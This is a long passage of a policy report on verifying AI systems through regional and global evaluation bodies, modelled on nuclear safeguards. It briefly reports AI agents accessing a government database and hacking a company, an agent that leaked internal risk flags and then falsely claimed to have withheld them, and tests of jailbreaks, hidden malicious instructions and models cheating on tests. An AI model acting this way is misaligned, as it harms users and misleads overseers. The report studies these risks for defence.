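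Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, states used their own inspectors to check each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as membership grows, because two states form one pair, but eleven form 55 and 190 form 17,955.

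One proposal would create a new inspectorate for AI that continuously monitors data such as electricity use and chip exports, and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically. States have tended not to demand an inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator.

A global AI inspectorate could manage without regional partners. The IAEA applies safeguards for about 190 states and has safeguards partnerships with only two regional bodies. A regional AI body would have to offer something the global one lacked, such as speakers of local languages, legal powers over local companies, or trained staff it could lend.

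Some governments already want both regional and global bodies to have a role. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a 22 September statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. It asks governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

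### What stands in the way

The biggest obstacle is American opposition. The day after the statement, the Security Council met to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China called for shared global governance, The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. China's support cannot make up for American refusal, because a global verifier without access to American developers would miss many of the most capable models.

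American company leaders were more receptive than their government. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and a rapid system for reporting incidents. Although neither company could commit the United States to a treaty, both could offer a regional body access within the limits of American law.

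The United States and China agreed to a much narrower arrangement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, with a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described mistrust and competition as obstacles to cooperation. An incident channel is probably the easiest place to start, because a country can warn another about a dangerous event without opening its laboratories to inspectors.

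AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the IAEA's material balance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that unless the designers of a global AI verifier solve this technical problem, they will copy the IAEA's form without the measurements that support its findings. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Open-weight models support his argument, since their spread is hard to control once they are released.

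These objections are weaker for large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early evidence that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but notes that they vary in maturity and need further testing. Even perfect monitoring of electricity would show only that somebody had trained a large model, so evaluators would still have to test what the model could do.

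A global body would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Enforcement would be difficult too, because if an AI verifier relied on the Security Council to act on serious violations, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers.

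The Lowy Institute article argues that countries without leading AI companies make more credible verifiers, because they have no national champion to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It concedes that Beijing would not see Australia as neutral, because Australia is allied with Washington. A regional body in Southeast Asia might seem more neutral, because its members have ties to both powers. A report that Singapore, Vietnam and the Philippines had all helped produce would be harder to dismiss as a favour to either side.

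### Who should do what

Regional bodies should decide which tasks they want to keep before any global verifier is set up. The division below follows the rule from nuclear verification that one body can do a job for both as long as the other can check it.

| Task | Regional body | Global verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Writes tests for local languages and public services | Writes common tests for dangerous abilities, with regional experts |
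| Local-language testing | Does all of it | Checks the scoring method |
| Running tests | Runs the tests assigned to it and shares the logs | Assigns tests, and runs those that no region can |
| Checking a sample of results | Provides logs and the means to repeat a test | Chooses the sample and repeats it |
| Incident reports | Investigates with local companies and regulators | Receives the first report at the same time and warns other regions |
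| Final judgement | Reports its own conclusion to its members | Reaches a separate conclusion for all states |

A good test of hacking ability is expensive to design and need not differ between Nairobi and Kuala Lumpur, so the global verifier should lead this work. If it worked alone, however, it might focus on the concerns of the countries that provide most of its budget. Regional experts should therefore have a vote on the common tests and keep the right to add their own. The regional body should handle tests in local languages, because a global office would have to hire speakers of hundreds of languages.

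Most of the duplication would occur in running the tests. Each test needs one body in charge, which could be the one with the best access to the model. For an unreleased American model, that would probably be an American institute, and for a hospital chatbot in Laos, it would be the regional body. The institute closest to a developer may also have the strongest reason to protect that developer, so it must hand over full logs and let others check its work. Developers would benefit much as plant operators did in Europe, because they would support one main test instead of several.

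The global verifier should choose which results to recheck only after the regional body has submitted all of them, so that the body cannot take less care with results it knows will not be rechecked. A small sample can be enough. If a body had falsified 5% of its results, rechecking 60 at random would catch at least one falsified result about 95% of the time, assuming the recheck exposed every falsified result in the sample. The verifier could recheck 30% of a new body's results in the first year and reduce the share to 10% if it found no unexplained differences. The lower rate would apply only while the regional body kept up its own work, as with the limit on IAEA inspections in Europe.

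Reports of serious incidents should reach both the regional body and the global verifier on the same day. ABACC collects operators' reports and passes on accounts monthly, which is far too slow for an AI agent breaking into computers. Incidents can also involve several regions. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. A regional body in Asia could have helped the victim, but the developer's records were in the United States.

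The first report should also go directly to the global verifier, so that no regional body can delay it to spare a member embarrassment. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked in the summer, suggested to the Security Council that sharing full agent traces should be mandatory. These records of what an agent did would let investigators in both regions work from the same evidence.

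The regional body and the global verifier should each publish their own final judgement. If the regional body finds that a chatbot is no more dangerous in Khmer than in English and the global verifier disagrees, readers should see both conclusions and the reasons for the difference. A joint verdict would tempt the two bodies to bargain over the wording.

The global verifier would also need information from outside the region. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes, as the IAEA does, between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. A regional body can test whether a declared model behaves as its developer claims. To find an undeclared model, inspectors may need chip export records or intelligence from several countries, which a global body is better placed to combine.

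### When a second test is worth paying for

The rule of "one job, one person" needs an exception for AI evaluation, because a second team with its own methods can catch abilities the first team missed. Rechecking a sample of the first team's results could expose false reporting or a technical fault, but it would probably miss the same abilities.

Independent repetition should therefore be limited to searches for the most dangerous abilities. Suppose five regional bodies each want results on ten new models, and a thorough search takes 540 person-days per model. If every body tests every model, they need 27,000 person-days. If only one body tests each model, they need 5,400. Rechecking a tenth of that work adds 540, and a second independent search of the three most capable models adds 1,620. The total is 7,560 person-days, 72% less than if every body tested every model.

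The second team should design its search before it sees the first team's methods, and the teams can compare their work afterwards. For routine tests with agreed questions, such as a check on a chatbot's welfare advice, one evaluation and a small recheck should be enough.

### Working without a global verifier

Regional bodies do not need to wait for a global one. Euratom's inspectors worked for thirteen years before the 1973 agreement, and ABACC began work about two years before its partnership with the IAEA took effect. Both had nuclear material accounts and experienced inspectors to offer when the IAEA began working with them. An AI body that starts now could be in the same position if it keeps records that others can check.

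For each evaluation, the regional body should keep the test questions, the model's answers, the scores, the software settings and the model file's hash. Twelve evaluations a year with 10,000 answers each, at 5,000 bytes per answer, would take only 600 megabytes, though logs from long hacking tests would take more. Keeping the model available is harder. Anyone can save an open-weight model, but the draft access agreement allows the body to use an old version of a closed model for only 12 months, so an outsider must recheck those results within that time.

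Until there is a global verifier, other evaluators can do the rechecking. Once several regional bodies exist, each could check the next in a circle. The EU's AI Office might check a Southeast Asian body, which would check a Gulf body, which would check the AI Office. No two of them would check each other, so no pair could trade lenient reports. For now the AI Office is the only one of the three that can run tests, so a new body would have to ask it or a national institute outside the region for help. If the small body in the staffing plan offered a tenth of its time in return, it would give up 72 person-days a year, slightly more than one evaluation takes.

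Developers may object to outsiders reading confidential logs. The 1973 agreement addresses a similar concern by letting the IAEA examine especially sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises without taking copies away. An outside evaluator could likewise read the logs in the regional body's secure room, choose some tests to repeat and leave with only the scores. The access agreement with the developer should permit this from the start.

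The body should also begin sharing incident reports with other regions, using a common form that they can agree on without a treaty. The channel between the United States and China is bilateral, so countries in Africa or Southeast Asia cannot count on a warning through it. A report could state what the system did, which version was involved, who was affected and whether the danger continues.

Finally, the founding agreement should promise any future global verifier the logs and the right to choose its own checks. In return, the members should ask for the protection ABACC obtained, which is treatment no less favourable than any comparable regional body receives. Otherwise the verifier might accept much of the AI Office's work but repeat everything a poorer region had done.

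## Producing results that other evaluators accept

A global verifier will give a regional body equal treatment only if it trusts the body's measurements. Nuclear laboratories have to earn the same trust. When ABACC sends a Brazilian sample to Argentina for analysis, both governments have to trust the result.

### How nuclear laboratories check each other

A laboratory calibrates its instruments on a reference material, a batch of uranium or plutonium whose composition a recognised laboratory has measured and certified. If an instrument gives the wrong figure for that material, staff discover the fault before they analyse an inspector's sample. Dunlap notes that ABACC's 1999 agreement with Euratom covers how the two organisations obtain, characterise and use these materials.

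Comparison exercises, such as those ABACC's laboratories join, can reveal errors that calibration misses. The IAEA runs them for destructive analysis, meaning chemical methods that use up the sample.

Even two excellent laboratories can disagree if their inspectors collected samples differently. The ABACC-Cristallini method covers sample collection for uranium hexafluoride, and because it is a certified standard, inspectors anywhere can follow the same written procedure.

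Finally, each laboratory states its uncertainty, so that others can tell a real disagreement from ordinary measurement error. The usual check divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties. Suppose one laboratory reports that a sample contains 4.02% uranium-235 and another reports 4.05%, each with an uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points. Then z is about 2.1, and one of the laboratories probably has a problem. If the second laboratory had stated an uncertainty of 0.03, z would be below 1 and the results would agree. A laboratory can therefore fail a comparison by understating its uncertainty as well as by measuring inaccurately.

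AI evaluators can use an open-weight model as a rough substitute for reference material, because every laboratory can download the same file and check its hash. But nobody can certify the model's true score on a test, since the score depends on how evaluators ask the questions. Evaluators can at most agree on the model's score under a written procedure.

### How much a clean sample proves

Nuclear inspectors calculate sample size with the formula n = N(1 − b^(1/D)), where b is the accepted chance of missing all D defective items among N. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, ten of them are defective, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all ten. They need to check 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 52 containers. If only one container were defective, they would need to check 190, so a sample large enough to find a widespread fault can easily miss a rare one.

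An AI model has no fixed stock of questions to sample from, so evaluators estimate an upper limit on its failure rate p instead. If 300 independent attempts produce no failures, they solve (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

The attempts have to be independent. If evaluators ask 30 questions ten times each, and the model always treats a given question the same way, the 300 attempts give only as much information as 30, and the limit is nearly 10%.

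The attempts also have to resemble the way people will use the model, which is hard to ensure when some users are hostile. A dishonest plant operator has to empty containers before inspectors choose which ones to measure, so choosing at random keeps the operator from knowing which containers to leave full. With an AI model, however, the evaluator tests first and the attacker then decides what to ask. Suppose one in 1,000 random rewordings of a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 300 rewordings has a 74% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then share it with others.

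Laboratories should report attacks separately from random tests, and state how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked and what they achieved. Results from two laboratories are comparable only if both laboratories put in similar effort.

### When two laboratories report different scores

Suppose one laboratory finds that a model completes 60% of its tasks and another finds 68%, each using its own random set of 200 tasks from the same pool. The standard error of the difference is

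√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 200) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

The 8-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors. Two laboratories with identical methods would see a gap at least that large about once in 11 comparisons, so this one may be due to chance.

The two laboratories can get a clearer answer by giving the model the same 200 tasks, because neither can then draw an easier set. Suppose the scores are again 60% and 68%, and the laboratories' results match on 170 tasks. Of the other 30, the model passed 7 only at the first laboratory and 23 only at the second. If the laboratories' methods were equivalent, those 30 tasks should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 23 would occur only about once in 190 comparisons. This paired test also identifies 30 tasks whose logs the laboratories can compare to find out why the results differed.

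The benefit shrinks when a model's results vary from run to run. If the laboratories disagreed on 100 tasks, splitting 42 to 58, their scores would not change, but chance could easily explain the gap between them. Running each task several times at each laboratory reduces this noise.

### One model, three scores

The International Network has run three joint testing exercises, the last in two parts.

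| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, exam questions | 14, for the exam questions only |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests | 10 |
| July 2025, first part | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks by agents | 9 |
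| July 2025, second part | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | Hacking puzzles | Not a language test |

The first exercise is the most useful for studying disagreement between evaluators, because three laboratories gave the same tests to one model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's laboratory first scored Llama at 89.9%, while the UK's scored it at 94.8% and the United States' at 96.4%. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams used the same examples.

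According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to two settings that determined how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. A model that reaches the text limit before giving its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is good. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

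The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, with stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5. Those margins match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so the remaining gap is about two combined standard errors. The gap could be due to chance or a small difference in method, and a paired test would help show which.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, each team deliberately wrote its own instructions. The scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers, were 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams used basic instructions, though Singapore also gave the model four examples.

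None of these scores is wrong. The British score shows what the model does with little help, and the American one is closer to what it can do. But the UK reported a margin of error of only 0.4 points, and the American score was more than nine points higher. The margin accounted for chance but not for the choice of instructions, which mattered far more. It would have badly misled a buyer who wanted to know the model's limits.

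### Who judges the answers

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third AI model judged the answers, and people then judged them again.

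On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores were slightly lower in most languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the English score was lower than the best score in another language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other, so an English score is not a reliable upper limit for other languages.

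The judge's errors were larger than many of the differences between languages. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, a model had opened with a warning but then given harmful details, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but still explained the requirements for the hair sample, and only the human annotator objected.

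A laboratory that knows how its judge errs can correct for it:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of answers as dangerous. A human check shows that it misses 30% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The true share of dangerous answers is then about (0.08 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.02), or 8.8%. The laboratory has to measure both error rates in each language, because a judge that works well in French may fail in Telugu.

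Translation can change what a question tests. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt a model into infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user did no harm. A regional body that covers several countries will often face this problem, and should record whose law and customs its annotators applied.

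Singapore ran the models and supplied the annotation guide and scoring software, although Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on separate systems. Adan and colleagues object to this concentration of control because it leaves participants dependent on the leading institute. It also weakens the comparison, because a fault in Singapore's software could have affected every language without causing visible disagreement.

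### Agents make comparison harder

In the first part of the third exercise, evaluators gave AI agents simulated tools, such as email and bank accounts, and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but involved a file with hidden malicious instructions or could easily end in a leak. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%.

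The stronger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The tasks were translations of each other, so a paired test would be more informative.

Canada's annotators also found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not operate the translated tools. A laboratory that counts only completed harm would mistake these failures for safety. The annotators expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

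Evaluators can even count results differently. The Canadian section gives the stronger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the French section gives 60%. The two institutes may have treated unscorable tasks differently, since 89 passes are 57% of 156 tasks but 60% of 148.

The AI judges did worse here than in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Telugu, Hindi and Swahili had the highest rates of disagreement. Adan and colleagues point out that the Network has no Indian member, so Telugu and Hindi had no home institute to check them.

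In the second part, three institutes gave two models hacking puzzles from two collections, Cybench and Intercode, usually with ten attempts at each puzzle. They began from a common setup and then varied one setting at a time. The models solved almost no extra puzzles when allowed to process 5 million tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text) instead of 2.5 million. Removing one of the models' tools or changing their instructions had no significant effect overall.

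When the institutes raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. The list of key findings, however, reverses the two models. A laboratory that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model, which is a good reason to publish logs along with conclusions.

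The evaluators' own mistakes caused some failures. One puzzle's instructions referred to the file encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so one attempt per puzzle would have been a poor measure of its ability. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

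### A later exercise by Singapore and South Korea

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the whole Network. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise between Singapore and South Korea. The two countries' institutes tested whether agents could do ordinary office and customer service jobs without leaking sensitive data. They used the same 12 scenarios, but each built its own software to run them.

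TinyFish's newsletter article *It did the job perfectly and leaked anyway* gives results for three agents, with ten runs per scenario. In one institute's tests, 15% to 35% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, compared with 16.7% to 58.3% in the other's. The low ends nearly match, but the high ends are about 23 points apart. Differences in the institutes' agent software, simulated users or scoring could each explain that gap, so sharing the scenarios was not enough to make the scores comparable.

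The article also describes an agent that noted it must not send internal risk flags to a customer, sent them, and then reported that it had withheld them. Evaluators should therefore score what an agent did with its tools, not its own account of the job.

### The Network's written advice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into guidance for outside evaluators, titled *Best Practice*. It covers automated tests, in which software or another model scores the answers, and is meant for evaluators using tests that others wrote.

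Once evaluators have set their aim, they should choose a test that fits it, inspect its questions by hand where possible, and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to tell the models apart.

Next, evaluators should work out how to get a fair performance from the model, using different questions from those in the final test. The Network suggests dividing the questions into three groups: two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% for refining the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. Without this separation, evaluators could keep adjusting the instructions until these happened to suit the final questions.

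The split makes final scores less precise for small tests. If a laboratory has 200 questions and keeps 50 for the final score, a result of 60% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points either way. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning. A regional laboratory with a few hundred questions in Lao might do better to tune on a separate set of cheap practice questions.

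During the test, evaluators should begin with small runs, repeat each question and keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge. They should also record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. The company matters because some companies run compressed or wrongly configured copies that perform worse. Evaluators can catch this by checking their first few results against published scores. They should also check whether the model cheats, for example by searching for answers online, and whether it shows signs of having noticed the test.

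This advice would have prevented much of the trouble in the joint exercises, but it omits much of what a regional body needs. The Network excluded attacks on safeguards, tests of what models tend to do, studies of human users and most problems specific to agents. A test of how often a welfare chatbot gives dangerous advice measures a tendency, so the guidance only partly covers it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that members will pay particular attention to agents next.

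The Network has also not settled what a laboratory should drop when it cannot afford everything. France's institute suggests first identifying which result would change a decision, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. A new laboratory should probably cut logs and human checks on a sample of answers last, because without them nobody can find its mistakes.

### Keeping test questions secret

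Other laboratories can check a result most easily when they can see the questions, but the body has to keep those questions from developers. The body can manage this conflict by keeping three sets of questions. It publishes one for practice, shares a second in confidence with laboratories taking part in comparisons, and shows the third to nobody until an outside evaluator needs to recheck a result.

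Before a test, the body can publish a hash of the secret file. If anybody later accuses it of changing the questions to get a particular result, it can show the file to an agreed expert, who checks that the file's hash matches the published one. The file should include random text, so that nobody can guess a short list of questions and confirm the guess by hashing it.

Testing a closed model on its developer's servers exposes the test questions to the developer. The access agreement should forbid the developer from keeping or training on them, but the body should assume that some will leak and should add new ones regularly.

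The body can also test for leaked questions. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 old questions and 68% on 200 new ones. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may be harder. The body can check this by giving both sets to a saved open-weight model that finished training before anyone wrote either set. If that model does equally well on both, the newer model has probably seen the old questions.

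### How a new laboratory could qualify

No organisation yet certifies AI evaluation laboratories, but a new laboratory could show what it can do by completing the following steps, supervised by an experienced institute or a group of universities.

1. **Reproduce a known result.** The laboratory takes an open-weight model and a test with published scores and full logs, and runs the test on its own computers. It compares its results with the published ones question by question and explains any gap larger than two standard errors. An old, easy test is good enough, because this step tests the laboratory and not the model.
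2. **Take a blind comparison.** The organiser gives several laboratories the same 300 questions and access to three models under code names. Two of these are secretly the same model, and the third has faults that the organiser has planted. At least one of the region's languages is included. Each laboratory submits its scores, logs and uncertainty before it sees anyone else's.
3. **Publish its error.** The laboratory reports how far its scores were from the group's, how often its judge disagreed with people, and which planted faults it missed. It gives separate figures for each language and type of test.
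4. **Test independently.** The laboratory evaluates a product that nobody else has tested, with an outside observer present. Another evaluator rechecks a large share of its results during the first year.

The duplicate model in the second step shows whether a laboratory's stated uncertainty is realistic. If the laboratory scores the two copies at 60% and 72% but claims a margin of 3 points, it has missed a source of variation in its own methods.

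In the third step, the laboratory should combine the error from its methods with the error from chance. Suppose chance gives a standard error of 3 points, and earlier comparisons show that competent laboratories' methods typically contribute 4 points. The combined standard error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. If the British laboratory had been able to do this for its reading test, its margin would have been much wider than 0.4.

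The organiser should not fail a laboratory for one surprising result. In any one comparison, a sound laboratory has about a 5% chance of being more than two standard errors from the right answer, so over ten comparisons it has a 37% chance of this happening at least once. A result more than two standard errors off should start an investigation, and it should count as a failure only if it is more than three off and the laboratory cannot explain it. Singapore's first maths score would have counted as a failure under this rule if the team had not found the cause, and Singapore's laboratory is now among the most experienced in the Network.

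Laboratories should run the comparison twice, once with shared software such as Inspect and once with their own. The shared software removes accidental differences, but a fault in it would affect every laboratory in the same way, and only the run with their own software could expose that fault.

The human work is manageable. The second step produces 900 answers in each language, and two people who each spend two minutes on every answer would need 60 hours in total per language. A translation office could do this work without running a model, so the organiser should require the laboratory to run the tests itself.

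A pass should cover only the languages and types of test in the comparison. A laboratory that has qualified to test chatbots in Malay, for example, has not shown that it can run a cyber range or that its judge can grade answers in Tamil. The pass should expire after a year, or sooner if the laboratory replaces its main software.

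## Stating what the body cannot vouch for

A laboratory can pass every comparison and still know nothing about a model it has not been allowed to test. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with undeclared sites. The IAEA addresses this by drawing one of two conclusions about most states each year, depending on what its inspectors were able to look for.

### The IAEA's two conclusions

The IAEA's broader conclusion is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", while its narrower one covers only the material that the state declared. It draws the broader conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol in force, because the protocol gives inspectors the information and access they need to look for hidden activity.

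Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. For 2024 the IAEA reached these conclusions about them:

| State's position | Number of states | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation still open | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
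| No Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Outdated protocol for states with little or no material | 15 | None |

The IAEA can take years to draw its broader conclusion about a state after a protocol enters into force. Morocco's protocol took effect in April 2011, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), but 2024 was the first year for which the IAEA drew that conclusion for Morocco. For 2025, the IAEA again drew it for 75 states, with 63 evaluations still open, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

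The 15 states in the last row probably have very little nuclear material to divert. But the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that their outdated protocol suspends both their duty to submit a first report on their material and the IAEA's right to inspect. Since the IAEA has no evidence about these states, it draws no conclusion.

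A state can also fail to receive the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The inspectors found no sign of a proliferation concern. In Iran, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities, and the European Union blamed Iran's lack of cooperation. Readers therefore need to know why a conclusion is missing before they treat its absence as an accusation.

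### Why Argentina and Brazil get the narrower conclusion

At the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, but Argentina and Brazil had not signed one. Brazil's entry in the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, parts of which date from early 2026, still lists none. The IAEA therefore vouches only for the two countries' declared material, even though ABACC also inspects their plants.

On paper, the Quadripartite Agreement also covers undeclared material. In the text published by the Centre for International Law, both states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, and the IAEA has a duty to ensure that these safeguards apply. But the IAEA has no routine way to search for undeclared material. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich point out in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that to visit a place where the state has declared no nuclear material,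 the IAEA would have to call for a special inspection, which is an exceptional procedure.

An Additional Protocol makes such visits routine. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they combine the request with an inspection there. They can also choose a location anywhere in the country and sample its air, water, soil or plants for traces of nuclear work. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to meet their request at a nearby location or by other means. The state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, the concern behind Brazil's panels at Resende, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

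IAEA staff also work out how a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. They sort the routes into those that take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. They focus most on short routes and those that involve sensitive material. They look for undeclared steps by analysing information at headquarters and using the protocol's access rights. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion.

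According to Jonas and colleagues, Brazil refuses a protocol, arguing that it puts new burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the states that have them neglect their promise to disarm. Brazil also objects to the cost and fears that more regulation would hold back its nuclear industry. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) added that protocols are voluntary, that nobody can make them a condition for using rights under the treaty, and that existing arrangements such as its own already provide credible assurances. The European Union and Japan, by contrast, regard a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol as the current standard of verification.

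Brazil is right that a protocol is voluntary, but inspectors may not be able to find a hidden plant without one. Its better argument is that mutual inspection gives extra assurance, because a neighbour with expert inspectors and a strong motive checks the same sites as the IAEA. However, both inspectorates go mainly to declared sites.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden enrichment plant, and that a search would find such a plant 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2% (0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95)). If inspectors visit only declared plants and find nothing wrong, the chance stays at 5%, unless the hidden plant would need uranium from a declared one. Mutual inspection makes taking uranium from declared plants harder, but it gives no protection against a hidden plant with its own supply. Neighbours may learn of a hidden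 site in other ways, as Argentina learned of the shafts at Cachimbo, but Argentina kept that knowledge to itself.

### How nuclear exporters used the narrower conclusion

In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 46 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, had to decide how far to trust ABACC. After seven years of debate, it agreed on new conditions for selling equipment and technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. The buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Until then, the buyer can instead apply safeguards with the IAEA that include a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. Argentina and Brazil could qualify this way.

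The decision started a debate over whether the group had declared ABACC equal to a protocol. Jonas and colleagues argue that it had not, since the words "pending this" keep the protocol as the eventual goal. They think the group accepted that mutual inspection provides more assurance than a comprehensive agreement alone but less than a protocol, and also considered that both countries already had the technology and that the arrangement had a clean history. A new regional body elsewhere might not get the same trust. Their interpretation is partly an inference about what 46 governments meant, but it fits the wording, and Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body.

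So the exporters accepted a weaker assurance for their own reasons, and the IAEA did not have to broaden its conclusion to suit them. The same separation would work for AI. A ministry might buy a lightly tested chatbot because it will only answer questions about library opening hours, but the evaluators should not overstate how thorough their tests were to justify the purchase.

### Uranium in a submarine

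Inspectors can lose sight of even declared material for years. Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which it says will carry only conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. So far, only India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have nuclear-powered submarines. The Arms Control Association notes that these submarines can stay at sea for long periods, outside the IAEA's supervision.

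Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement provides special procedures for this case:

1. The state informs the IAEA, through ABACC, that it intends to use nuclear material for propulsion. It makes clear that this will not break its other undertakings, and that the material will not go into weapons while the procedures apply.
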